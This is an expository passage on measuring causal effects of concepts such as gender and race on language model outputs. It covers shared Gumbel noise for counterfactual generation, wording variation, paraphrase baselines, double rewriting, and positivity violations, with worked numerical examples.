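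In the workplace and home example, the effect is 0.10 in both contexts, so any mixture of the two gives the correct average. If the masculine output at home were 0.22 instead, the effect there would fall to 0.02 and the average effect over all sentences would be 0.06. Templates that describe only workplaces would still give 0.10, and writing more of them would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 0.06.

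Amini and colleagues found a low cosine similarity between the estimates from their translated templates and those from the treebanks. They attribute this to the difference between template and natural sentences. The gendered adjectives they inserted to steer the translation may also have contributed, since "handsome" and "pretty" can differ in more than gender.

A researcher may deliberately choose a narrow population of sentences. For example, someone studying how a model resolves pronouns in sentences about jobs may want an average over only those sentences, and Amini and colleagues accept this use.

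### Choosing the output to compare

The estimators work for any number computed from the model's output, but the choice of number affects the answer. To measure a concept's effect on a word's probability, researchers can subtract either the probabilities or their logarithms. Suppose an edit raises one word's probability from 0.02 to 0.04 and another's from 0.40 to 0.42. The difference in probability is 0.02 for both. The difference in log-probability is 0.69 for the first word, whose probability doubled, and 0.05 for the second. Log-probabilities therefore suit questions about relative change and rare words, while differences in plain probability measure how often the model's behaviour would differ.

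Amini and colleagues used log-probabilities to measure gender bias in adjectives. They took sentences in which an adjective described the noun, hid the adjective and asked RoBERTa to predict it, once with a masculine noun and once with a feminine one. For each of 30 adjectives a, they computed

median of ln [p(a | masculine, z) / p(a | feminine, z)]

over all pairs. A positive value means that the adjective is typically more probable after a masculine noun. Where an adjective has two forms, such as "hermoso" and "hermosa", they added the two probabilities so that grammatical agreement would not count as bias. RoBERTa favoured "hermoso/hermosa" (beautiful) for feminine nouns and "racional" (rational) for masculine ones.

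They chose the median because the predictions were noisy and a few extreme pairs can dominate a mean. The result describes a typical pair rather than an average effect in the strict sense. The median difference also requires pairs, because two separate groups of sentences do not show how the differences within individual contexts are distributed.

For a classifier, the natural output to compare is the probability of a class, such as "positive". Comparing only the predicted labels would discard information, since an edit that lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.55 leaves the label unchanged. If the answer is a single token, as in a multiple-choice question, a researcher with access to the model's probabilities can get the answer's probability from one run. Without that access, the researcher has to estimate it by running the model repeatedly and counting the answers.

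Generated text is harder to compare because the model normally samples each token at random, so the same prompt can produce many different texts. A researcher can score each text, for instance for politeness, and define f(c, z) as the expected score over all the texts the model might generate. The average score over several runs then estimates each f(c, z), and the paired estimator works as before. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero makes the output at least approximately deterministic, but the estimated effect then applies to the model at that setting, which may not be the one people use.

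### Reusing the sampling noise

When a sampled answer changes after an edit, the cause may be the edit or merely a different random draw. Two research groups independently proposed to separate them by keeping the random part of the process fixed. They built on the Gumbel-max trick, an established method for drawing a token from a probability distribution:

1. Compute the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary.
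2. For each token, draw a random number from the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)).
3. Add the two numbers and select the token with the highest sum.

This procedure samples tokens with exactly the model's own probabilities. All the randomness is in the numbers from step 2, so we can save them, change the prompt and reuse them. The table shows this for a two-token vocabulary, with invented noise values of 0.20 for "A" and 0.50 for "B".

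| Probabilities of A and B | Sum for A | Sum for B | Selected token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 (original prompt) | −0.51 + 0.20 = −0.31 | −0.92 + 0.50 = −0.42 | A |
| 0.7 and 0.3 (first edit) | −0.36 + 0.20 = −0.16 | −1.20 + 0.50 = −0.70 | A |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (second edit) | −0.69 + 0.20 = −0.49 | −0.69 + 0.50 = −0.19 | B |

The first edit makes A more probable, so A stays selected, as it would with any noise values that originally selected A. In general, counterfactual stability means that another token can replace the selected one only if the new token's probability has grown by a larger factor (or shrunk by a smaller one). The second edit favours B, and with these noise values B is selected.

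Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, used this method with Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. They saved the state of the random number generator at every token because the regenerated run begins partway through the text. If they had only started both runs with the same seed, the random numbers in the second run would not match the original positions. Saving the generator's state also takes far less memory than saving the noise values for the whole vocabulary.

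In one test, they changed a captain's name from Lyra to Maeve in the first sentence of a story and had Llama regenerate the rest with the original noise. The new story matched the old one word for word for two sentences, then diverged and ended happily instead. In a larger test with 2,000 questions, they replaced a random token in each answer and regenerated what came after it. Reusing the noise gave continuations closer to the original than fresh noise did.

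Another experiment shows that comparing separate groups can also miss an effect. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama generate census records for 114 fictional people, then changed each person's sex and regenerated the rest of the record with the same noise. Income stayed the same or fell in most records changed from male to female, and stayed the same or rose in most records changed from female to male. The median incomes of men and women in the original records were identical, so comparing them would not have revealed this difference. The sample is small, however.

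The researchers measured the direct effect of sex on income by keeping attributes such as occupation fixed, and the total effect by letting everything after the person's sex change. The total effect varied more from person to person.

Saved noise is available only for text that the researcher generated. For existing text, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues infer noise that could have produced it in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (2024). At each position, they randomly draw the highest sum of model score and noise and assign it to the token that occurred. They then draw a sum for every other token from a distribution cut off at that maximum. Subtracting the model's scores from these sums leaves the noise.

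Their experiments changed the model instead of the prompt. In one, they edited GPT-2 XL to place the Louvre in Rome, then used the inferred noise to regenerate 75 sentences about the Louvre in Paris. About 55 percent of the new versions mentioned Rome as its location, and many differed from the originals in unrelated details. The procedure also works for an edited prompt, but an early difference in wording can likewise lead to more differences later, because each token depends on all the previous ones.

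A more recent method adjusts how strongly the old noise influences the new text. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) uses it to improve student essays while keeping them close to the original. The generated texts are meant as helpful examples for students, so they don't need to follow the model's normal probabilities. They do need to follow them when the goal is to estimate an effect, so the noise can't be adjusted freely in that case.

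### Does an effect estimate need shared noise?

Sharing the noise makes the estimate more precise without changing the average effect. The average stays the same because the expected difference between two scores equals the difference between their expected values, however the two draws are related. Suppose an output of A scores 1 and B scores 0, and an edit raises the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.7, an effect of 0.1. The two outputs differ in 46 percent of pairs with independent draws, in both directions, but in only 10 percent with shared Gumbel noise, always from B to A. The variance of the difference falls from 0.45 to 0.09, so a fifth as many pairs give the same precision.

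*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) also reports that researchers need fewer samples when they compare different models under the same source of randomness. For edited prompts, the reduction is probably smaller in long texts, because the noise is tied to positions in the text and is no longer relevant once the two versions have diverged.

Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, questions whether we need shared noise to say what a model would have produced. He argues that we can find out what it might have answered to another prompt by running it on that prompt. Knowing its answer to the first prompt doesn't help, because the model draws each output at random from probabilities that depend only on its input. This approach works with any model, including commercial ones whose sampling process outsiders can't control.

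His main argument is that the model's probabilities do not determine how its outputs under two prompts are paired. When an edit raises A from 0.6 to 0.7, counterfactual stability requires every draw that gave A before the edit to give A afterwards. But we could also pair the draws so that half of those that gave A switch to B, while every draw that gave B switches to A. The probability of A after the edit is still 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, but the outputs now differ in 70 percent of pairs instead of 10 percent. No experiment on the model's output probabilities could tell us which pairing is correct. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and justify the Gumbel version by its simplicity and its long use in models of human choice.

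One can require counterfactual stability without using the Gumbel-max trick, which also changes probabilities when stability does not require it. Beckers gives an example with three possible outputs, where the middle one occurred under the original prompt. Under the new prompt, the model gives that output zero probability and the other two outputs 0.40 and 0.60. Stability rules out neither of those two, but the Gumbel-max trick changes their probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65. Beckers proposes excluding only the outputs that stability forbids and otherwise keeping the model's own probabilities.

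The objection doesn't affect the average effect, which is the same whether the noise is independent or shared. But it undermines claims about individual outputs, such as how many of the fictional men would have earned less as women, because those numbers depend on how the researcher chose to connect the random draws. Chatzi and colleagues note that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application, and that it is no longer guaranteed under two common settings that restrict sampling to the most probable tokens.

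Stability can also preserve a token whose meaning has changed. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* describes a game in which a model meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. In a second situation it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face the animal. Reusing the noise makes option 2 more probable in the second situation because the same token occurred in the first, even though the cautious choice now has a different number. The paper proposes classifying each action by its meaning, such as cautious or courageous, and carrying over that category instead of the token. Averaged over the noise, the results again match the probabilities the model gives when run directly on the second situation.

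## Replacements that change more than the concept

Replacing "man" with "woman" in a medical record changes the patient's gender, but it also changes the tokens the language model receives. A replacement word may be rarer in the training data, longer, split into more tokens, or more formal, and any of these properties can affect the model's output. Yang and colleagues therefore describe every edit as a compound treatment, an intervention on both the concept and the particular words that express it.

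### One concept value, many wordings

Suppose a model reads "The patient is a ___ with chest pain" and f is the probability that it recommends a specialist. With invented numbers, f is 0.70 for "man", 0.62 for "gentleman", 0.64 for "woman" and 0.60 for "lady". The effect of being male then depends on the pair of words that the researcher picks:

| | minus "woman" (0.64) | minus "lady" (0.60) |
|---|---|---|
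| "man" (0.70) | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| "gentleman" (0.62) | −0.02 | 0.02 |

Treatment variation irrelevance is the assumption that rules this out. It requires every wording of a concept value to give the same output in a given context. If v and v′ are two wordings of the same value, then

f(v, z) = f(v′, z)

for every context z. Only under this assumption does the expression f(c, z) have a single value, since c names a concept value and not a string of words. VanderWeele (2018), in the eAppendix for *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework*, makes the same demand of interventions in general: an intervention is well defined only if each individual has one outcome, or one distribution of outcomes, under it. In the table, "make the patient female" fails this test, while "write 'woman' in the blank" passes.

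Causal theorists disagree about whether treatment variation irrelevance is part of the consistency assumption. Pearl argues in *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference* that consistency is a theorem, which holds even when versions of a treatment have side effects. We can accept this for a language model, because the output for a text containing "lady" is certainly the output that inserting "lady" would produce. But it is still in doubt whether the result holds for women described in other words, and claiming that it does requires treatment variation irrelevance, whether or not we count that as part of consistency.

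Yang and colleagues take three responses from the causal inference literature. A researcher can define the treatment more narrowly, show that the effect is stable across wordings, or estimate an average over wordings. The narrow definition is exact, but a result about "man" and "woman" may be less interesting than one about gender. The average requires weights. In the example, the effect is 0.04 if all four words count equally and 0.056 if "man" and "woman" each make up 90 percent of the mentions of their gender.

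Even a long word list specifies only one version of a concept. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses a list to swap "she" with "he", "mother" with "father" and so on, partly because a language model making the edits could introduce other demographic changes. This method keeps names but swaps every gendered word, whoever it refers to. "Mary called her father" would become "Mary called his mother", which keeps a woman's name and changes the parent.

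### How much the choice of cue matters

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) measured how much results can differ between cues for the same demographic group. They asked Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2 for advice on health, salaries and legal problems, using 14.8 million prompts in total. They signalled the user's race in four ways: a first name, an explicit statement, an earlier conversation with a user from that group, and a version of the request rewritten in African American Vernacular English. For gender they used all of these except dialect. Most of the cues add text instead of replacing tokens, but they raise the same question of whether different cues are interchangeable.

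Different types of cue for a user's race were not interchangeable. For each prompt, the researchers computed how far adding a cue moved the model's answer. Across prompts, these shifts correlated at about 0.98 between Black and white users signalled by the same type of cue, but only at about 0.66 between different types of cue for the same group. The shifts therefore depended more on the type of cue than on the group it was meant to signal.

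In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues implied racial differences in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. Gender differences did the same in eight combinations. An audit using a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the difference in 32.4 percent of cases for race and 22.6 percent for gender. With so many prompts, even slight departures from equality count as reversals, so these figures don't show how large the differences are.

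Part of the explanation is that the cues differ in strength. When asked to guess the user's race, Llama and GPT-5.2 identified more than 99 percent of the users explicitly described as Black, but at most about 36 percent of those with names typical of Black Americans. The cues also had different effects on the prompt's reading level, which predicted the answers in all nine combinations. Dialogue histories raised it and dialect lowered it. OLMo2 never guessed that a user writing in dialect was Black, yet its answers differed more between dialect and standard English than those of the other two models. The wording must have affected those answers through something other than a racial classification that the model could report.

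Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting a separate result for each cue, together with the range. This is the second of the three responses above, and here it shows that the effect is unstable, which a pooled figure would have hidden.

### Comparing edits with paraphrases

A researcher with only one version of an edit can still compare its effect on the output with that of a harmless rewording. Yang and colleagues did this on 919 case descriptions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, after removing those where gender was clinically relevant. They swapped all the gendered words in each case and, separately, paraphrased one sentence. An 8-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer after 14.9 percent of the gender swaps and 14.1 percent of the paraphrases, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.27). Without the paraphrases, a reader would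 probably have taken the 14.9 percent as evidence of gender bias.

A 70-billion-parameter version changed its answer less often than the smaller model, but the gap between its rates for gender swaps (7.4 percent) and paraphrases (6.0 percent) was statistically significant (p = 0.038). The often-quoted match between the two rates therefore applies only to the smaller model.

The comparison is fair only if the paraphrase changes about as much text as the edit. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B answer two questions about whether patients needed care. Paraphrases that changed 5 percent of the tokens flipped 5 to 6 percent of the answers, and paraphrases that changed 60 percent flipped 13 to 14 percent. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.2 write a separate paraphrase for each edit, allowing up to 50 attempts to match the edit's share of changed tokens to within half a percentage point. For a gender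 swap that changed a single token, the matching paraphrase replaced "somewhat intense ache" with "fairly intense ache".

Because flip counts ignore smaller changes in probability, the researchers also used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If P and Q are the model's answer distributions before and after an edit, and M is their average, then

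JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(k) log₂ [P(k)/M(k)] + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂ [Q(k)/M(k)]

where the sums run over the possible answers k. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, the divergence is about 0.02.

For each case, the researchers subtracted the divergence caused by the paraphrase from the divergence caused by the edit. They used a paired t-test to check whether the mean of these differences was above zero. Pairing removes the variation caused by some cases being more sensitive than others to change of any kind.

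They applied this approach to MedPerturb, a dataset whose creators had reported that language models' medical decisions are sensitive to a patient's gender and writing style. They used 100 cases, three questions per case, two Llama-3.1 models and four edits: swapping gender, removing gender, adding expressions of uncertainty, and adding colourful language such as "really" and exclamations. Testing five measures of change for each combination of question, model and edit gave 120 tests. After correction for the number of tests, five were significant, all from the colourful edits with the smaller model, and neither gender edit had a significant result.

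The choice of baseline strongly affected these counts. The researchers also compared each edit with repeated answers to the unchanged prompt, which vary because of random sampling. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit's effect exceeded this random variation, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of paraphrasing. The two comparisons use different statistics, so the change of baseline may not explain the whole drop. Still, a researcher who controls only for sampling noise can easily mistake an effect of rewording for an effect of gender.

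Paraphrases are also imperfect controls. A reworded symptom can suggest a different diagnosis, and the edit is then compared against a baseline that is too high because the paraphrase changed the meaning too. Matching paraphrases to edits worked for nearly all gender edits but often failed for style edits, some of which were several times as long as the original. Where it failed, the paraphrases changed too few tokens. This may have helped the colourful edits reach significance, although half of their paraphrases came within 3 percent of the target.

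### What equal amounts of change can hide

Two edits can flip the same number of answers and have very different effects. Suppose a model decides whether to recommend a specialist for each of 1,000 male patients. Making every patient female changes 140 answers, all from yes to no. Paraphrasing changes 70 answers from yes to no and 70 from no to yes. Both edits have a flip rate of 14 percent, but the first lowers the share of patients recommended a specialist by 14 percentage points and the second leaves it unchanged.

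The Jensen-Shannon divergence also ignores the direction of change, since a fall from 0.95 to 0.85 and a rise from 0.85 to 0.95 give the same number. These measures compare the size of changes, while the average effect is a mean of signed differences. The MedQA result for the smaller model is therefore compatible with either a gender effect of zero or a consistent one.

Small effects are especially easy to miss when only the size of each change is measured. Suppose that rewording a text shifts the log-odds of an answer at random, with a standard deviation of 2, and that changing the gender adds a constant shift of 0.5. The root mean square of the changes rises only from 2 to 2.06. The random part averages out in the mean of the signed changes. With 4,472 texts, the standard error of that mean is about 0.03, so a shift of 0.5 is easy to detect.

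Yang and colleagues use a signed regression for this purpose. For each text i they compute Δᵢ, the model's output for the edited text minus its output for the paraphrase, and fit the equation

Δᵢ = β dᵢ + εᵢ

where dᵢ is +1 if the edit changed male to female and −1 if it changed female to male, and εᵢ is the remaining variation. The least-squares estimate of β is the mean of dᵢΔᵢ. This is close to the paired estimator: multiplying by dᵢ turns every difference to face the same way, female minus male, and the paraphrase takes the place of the original text.

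Using both directions can also cancel score differences caused by the editing itself. Suppose gender has an effect of −0.5, but the swapped texts also score 0.3 higher than the paraphrases because of how they were edited. Then Δ is −0.2 for male-to-female edits and 0.8 for female-to-male edits. Multiplying by d gives −0.2 and −0.8. If the two directions are equally common, the extra 0.3 cancels and the mean is −0.5.

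The researchers tested the regression on Bias-in-Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. They asked two Qwen3 models to name the profession in 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.52 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.49 in the 32-billion-parameter model. A shift of 0.5 would lower a probability of 0.50 to 0.38, but few biographies had a probability near 0.50, since the log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20. The bias was therefore consistent in direction but seldom changed the answer. In the larger model, gender swaps flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrases did.

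This success makes some of the paper's other null results less conclusive. On DiscrimEval, a set of decisions such as whether to approve a request, Llama-3.1-70B's log-odds of "yes" were on average 1.00 higher for a Black person than for an otherwise identical white person. None of the 14 demographic comparisons was significant against the paraphrases, but those tests compared amounts of change over only 70 scenarios. The researchers did not apply the signed regression, which they considered less suited to comparisons with a single reference person. This lack of significance is therefore weak evidence against a consistent preference. Yang and colleagues interpret null results as a failure to distinguish an edit from the baseline, not as proof that the concept has no effect.

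The effects of paraphrasing do not always average out, so signed averages also need a baseline. When the researchers repeated an older study of racial bias in pain treatment with GPT-2 Large, paraphrasing significantly shifted the mean probability of refusing treatment in 18 of 28 comparisons. Changing the patient's race or gender did so in only five.

The regression cannot remove the effects of other differences between the swapped words. If a model's output changes partly because "she" is rarer than "he", that change reverses sign with the direction of the edit, just as an effect of gender would, so it remains in β. The estimate is therefore for gender as the swapped words express it.

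### Rewriting twice

A language model that rewrites whole texts makes many small changes that nobody requested. It may correct spelling, tidy the formatting or smooth the style. Only the rewrite has these changes, so the paired estimator, which compares it with the original, mixes their effect with the concept's. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (2025) calls the analogous problem in medicine "version confounding" and treats it as a fault of study design rather than a chance imbalance.

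In *RATE*, Reber and colleagues correct for it by rewriting every text twice. The first rewrite changes the concept and the second changes it back, and the estimator compares the two rewrites with each other. Write R(x, c) for the rewrite of text x that gives the concept the value c. The individual estimates are

- for a text with value c₁: f(R(R(x, c₀), c₁)) − f(R(x, c₀))
- for a text with value c₀: f(R(x, c₁)) − f(R(R(x, c₁), c₀))

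and their mean over all texts estimates the average effect. The original text appears only as the input to the first rewrite. Here f is the score from a reward model, which is typically a fine-tuned language model, so the outcome is a model's output.

The researchers tested this with a concept that should have no effect: whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did, and GPT-4o, which wrote the edits, corrected the typos unasked. One review scored as follows:

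| Version | Begins with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with its rewrite suggests that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero. Across the dataset, the estimates from single rewrites and from comparing separate groups of reviews became more negative as the researchers added typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. The researchers also ran a similar test of how a review's length affects a sentiment classifier. As they strengthened the correlation between length and positive sentiment in the data, the single-rewrite estimate again drifted, though much less than the group comparison, while the double-rewrite estimate did not drift.

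The second rewrite also helps check whether the editor changed only the concept. If so, changing the concept back would restore the original distribution of scores. This did not happen in a dataset of chatbot answers rewritten for sentiment, which revealed unrequested changes without anyone having to list them.

Reber and colleagues prove that the estimator is unbiased under two assumptions. One is that the unrequested changes have the same distribution whichever way the concept changes. An editor that lengthens texts when making them positive and shortens them when making them negative would violate this assumption. The other is additivity, which means that the score is the sum of two parts. The first depends on the concept and the properties that rewriting preserves, and the second depends on the properties that rewriting alters. The second part then has the same expected value for both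 rewrites, so it cancels when we subtract.

If additivity fails, the double rewrite estimates the effect in a different population. Suppose a positive review scores 5 without typos and 3 with them, and a negative review scores 2 and 1. The effect of sentiment is 3 in clean reviews and 2 in reviews with typos. An editor that always corrects typos gives an estimate of 3 even if every original review has typos.

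The method also needs an editor whose changes are not exactly reversible. A word list that turns "he" into "she" and back restores the original text, so rewriting twice would give the ordinary paired estimator. Repeated rewriting also cannot help when the concept doesn't apply to the text. For example, when GPT-4o was asked to make a neutral question about folding clothes negative, it produced the phrase "annoyingly the same size".

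### Two failures with different remedies

The problems in this section can arise even when both texts of a pair are ordinary. "A man with a headache" and "a woman with a headache" both occur in medical writing, but they differ in more than gender. A positivity failure, by contrast, occurs when one of the concept values has no probability in the context, as in "The man gave birth to 6 babies".

The remedy for one problem does not fix the other. Trying more wordings for "man" will not make the childbirth sentence more probable, and removing such sentences from the data will not make "man" and "gentleman" equivalent. A paraphrase baseline can even mislead when positivity fails. Any paraphrase of "The woman gave birth to 6 babies" is still an ordinary sentence, but changing "woman" to "man" makes it a very strange one. If the edit changes the output more than the paraphrase does, the extra change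 may come from the strangeness rather than the gender.

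## What positivity requires and what is lost without it

The propensity of a concept value is its probability given the context. Positivity requires every propensity to be above zero:

P(C = c | Z = z) > 0

for every concept value c and every context z in the target population. In the childbirth example, the propensity of a masculine noun is zero or close to it, but this only matters to researchers whose target population includes sentences about childbirth.

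Zivich and colleagues use a slightly stricter version, which requires every propensity to be at least some fixed ε > 0. The two versions differ when there are infinitely many contexts, because every propensity can then be above zero while some are arbitrarily close to it.

Positivity does not depend on the outcome, so the condition is the same for a model's output as for a human reader's response. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, study human responses, such as how long people take to answer a polite or a rude email. They explain that we must see both polite and rude emails at every level of the confounding properties, such as topic. Otherwise we cannot separate the effect of politeness from that of topic.

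### Where the adjustment formula uses positivity

The adjustment formula takes the mean output for texts with the value c in context z, E[f | C = c, Z = z], and averages it over all contexts. If the pair (c, z) never occurs, there are no outputs to average, so both that mean and the average over contexts are undefined.

A rule that fits the observed data can still be wrong about cases missing from the data, as an example in *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* shows. Half of the subjects start with a score of 0 and half with a score of 1. Treatment would add 1 to the score, but nobody in the data receives it. Under a false rule, the score stays the same without treatment and becomes 0 with treatment. Both this rule and the true one fit every observation. If everyone received the treatment, the false rule would predict an average score of 0, while the true average would be 1.5.

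Inverse-propensity weighting, another way to compute the adjusted average, has the same problem. It weights each output by one over the propensity of the text's concept value. In the earlier example of 100 sentences about the workplace and home, masculine nouns fill 20 percent of the home sentences. Each of the 10 masculine home sentences therefore has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, so together they represent all 50 home sentences. The 40 masculine workplace sentences each have a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, which also adds up to 50. The weighted mean is (50 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.30)/100 = 0.45, the mean output if every noun were masculine. The same calculation for the feminine sentences gives 0.35, and the difference is the correct effect, 0.10. If no home sentence had a masculine noun, the propensity there would be 0 and the weight, 1/0, would be undefined.

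### A range instead of a number

Suppose half of the sentences are still about home, but all of them now have feminine nouns. We have the model's outputs only for existing sentences.

| Context | Masculine nouns | Output, masculine | Output, feminine | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 80% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Home | 0% | Unknown | 0.20 | Unknown |

The effect in workplace sentences is still 0.10. The unknown output is a probability, so it lies between 0 and 1, and the effect at home lies between 0 − 0.20 = −0.20 and 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. Each context makes up half of the population, which gives these limits for the average effect:

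- lowest: 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × (−0.20) = −0.05
- highest: 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.45

Every value in this range is compatible with the data, including zero. Zivich and colleagues mention such bounds as an alternative when the data do not determine a single value.

A million more sentences of the same kind would not narrow the range. We could estimate the known outputs and the share of each context more precisely, but none of the new sentences would have a masculine noun at home. The width of the range is the share of contexts that lack a value (0.5) multiplied by the width of the possible outputs (1), and neither depends on sample size.

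Many standard calculations nevertheless return a single number, because each one makes an assumption about the missing output:

| Calculation | Implied output for masculine nouns at home | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the existing masculine outputs, divided by the number of all sentences | 0 | −0.05 |
| The same sum, divided by the total of its weights | 0.60, as at work | 0.25 |
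| Regression in which gender has the same effect in both contexts | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The regression gives the right answer if the missing output is 0.30, as in the original example. But it fits the three known outputs perfectly whatever the missing output is, so its fit is no evidence that the effect is the same at home.

Assumptions can also narrow the range without reducing it to a single number. If we assume that a masculine noun never lowers the output, the average effect lies between 0.05 and 0.45. If we also assume that the effect at home is at most twice the effect at work, the upper limit falls to 0.15. Both assumptions need support from outside these data.

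The range becomes much wider if every sentence counts as a separate context. In the original example, the mean output was 0.54 for the 50 masculine sentences and 0.26 for the 50 feminine ones. If we know nothing about the output each sentence would have with the other gender, the average effect can be anywhere from −0.36 to 0.64. Whenever each context occurs with only one value, the range has a width of 1 and includes zero. We got 0.10 earlier by sorting the sentences into two contexts and assuming that sentences about the same place were otherwise comparable.

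### Impossible, unseen and rare combinations

Epidemiologists often study treatments that they did not assign, so they have written a great deal about positivity. Their names for its violations vary, but the main distinctions are these:

| Violation | Propensity in the population | Other names | Does more data help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Zero | Deterministic, strict, theoretical | No |
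| Sampling | Above zero, but the sample has no such case | Stochastic, random | Yes, if the same contexts recur |
| Near | Very small | Practical | Yes, but slowly |

Researchers draw the boundaries between types of positivity violation differently. For example, Spreafico (2025), in *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, uses "near-violation" both for treatments that are rare in the data and for those that are possible but missing from it.

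**Structural violations.** A person born without a uterus cannot have a hysterectomy, and *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* concludes that the effect of the operation is undefined for such people. Penicillin for patients with a known allergy to it is a less clear case. Doctors occasionally prescribe it by mistake, so the propensity is not exactly zero, but Zivich and colleagues still describe the violation as structural. Someone who knows the subject has to judge whether such mistakes are common enough to study and whether the comparison is worth making.

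**Sampling violations.** *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* explains that positivity requires only that no combination is structurally impossible. If a combination is missing by chance, the effect is still identifiable, meaning it could be determined from unlimited data.

The data alone may not show which kind of violation has occurred. Zivich and colleagues present a sample of 246 people with two yes-or-no characteristics. All 15 people with neither characteristic received the treatment. The sample could come from a population in which such people are always treated, or from one in which 1 percent of them go untreated. Zivich and colleagues call the sample unlucky in the second case, but the probability that all 15 would be treated is 0.99¹⁵, or 86 percent. We would need 299 people of this type to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one who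 was untreated.

*Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* says that, of the three usual assumptions, researchers can check only positivity directly against data. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* says they can only partially assess it. The example supports the more cautious wording, since checking the data would reveal the empty group but not why it is empty. The exception is when the researcher makes a claim only about the units in the sample, as when the target population is a fixed set of test sentences. A combination missing from the sample is then missing from the population too.

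More data removes sampling violations when there are few contexts and each occurs often. Zivich and colleagues point out that it doesn't when the context includes even one continuous variable, such as exact age, because two people rarely share a value. Text has the same problem because whole contexts seldom recur. A researcher has to group similar contexts or use a statistical model that uses information from some contexts to make estimates for others. Such a model can estimate the propensity of treatment at age 55 from people of other ages, but its accuracy depends on the assumption about how the propensity changes with age.

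Flexible machine-learning methods also make such assumptions, sometimes through their settings. Zivich and colleagues fitted a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to the sample of 246 people. When each final group in a tree had to contain at least ten people, the estimated propensities were close to those from a simple regression. When the minimum was five, the forest could estimate the propensity of going untreated as zero for the 15 people, which again led to division by zero.

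In a near-violation of positivity, a propensity is very small but not zero. The formula is still defined, but the estimate depends on very few texts. Suppose 1 percent of the home sentences have masculine nouns. In a corpus of 1,000 sentences, that is five sentences, each with a weight of 100, and together they carry half the weight in the masculine mean. If one of them has an output of 0.80 instead of 0.30, the estimated effect rises by 0.05, which is half the true effect.

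Researchers often cap extreme weights to prevent this. The cap makes the estimate more stable but restores some of the confounding, because the rare texts no longer represent their whole context. With a maximum weight of 20, the five sentences count as 100 instead of 500. We then divide by the total weight and get a masculine mean of 0.55 and an estimated effect of 0.20, twice the true value.

Spreafico tested the problem by simulating the survival of patients whose treatment could change at each visit. Patients in poor health seldom went untreated. Even minor near-violations made the weighted estimates much less stable and increased both their variance and their bias, especially when she capped the weights aggressively. The weights in her simulations multiply across visits, so the damage is probably greater than with a single concept in a text, but a small propensity leads to a large weight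 in both cases.

Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, caution that sparse data can increase bias without increasing variance. Although a wide confidence interval indicates an unstable estimate, a narrow one therefore does not prove that positivity holds.

### Nouns with only one gender

Grammatical gender in Spanish provides a clear structural violation. "Programador" has a feminine counterpart, but "puente" (bridge) is masculine and has none. The noun's lemma is part of the context, so we have

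P(feminine | lemma = "puente") = 0

and the same is true of nearly every noun for a thing. In the full causal graph that Amini and colleagues use, an arrow runs from the lemma to the gender, because the choice of noun can determine the gender. Setting the gender to feminine would remove this arrow, but modern Spanish has no feminine "puente" to put in the sentence. "La puente" is simply an agreement error, and the model's response to it would not tell us the effect of gender.

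The remaining option is to change the noun. We could replace "el puente" with "la pasarela" (feminine), but a "pasarela" is a footbridge. Even close synonyms differ in other ways. "Ordenador" (masculine) and "computadora" (feminine) both mean "computer", but the first is the usual word in Spain and the second is common in Latin America, so a change in output could come from the region the word suggests. Amini and colleagues recognise that such an edit intervenes on the lemma instead of the gender, and restrict their analysis of gender to nouns for people and animals.

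This restriction excludes most nouns. In the training and development data from AnCora, the larger of their two treebanks, Amini and colleagues have 1,232 nouns for analyzing gender and 21,294 for analyzing number. Number does not have the same problem because things can be singular or plural.

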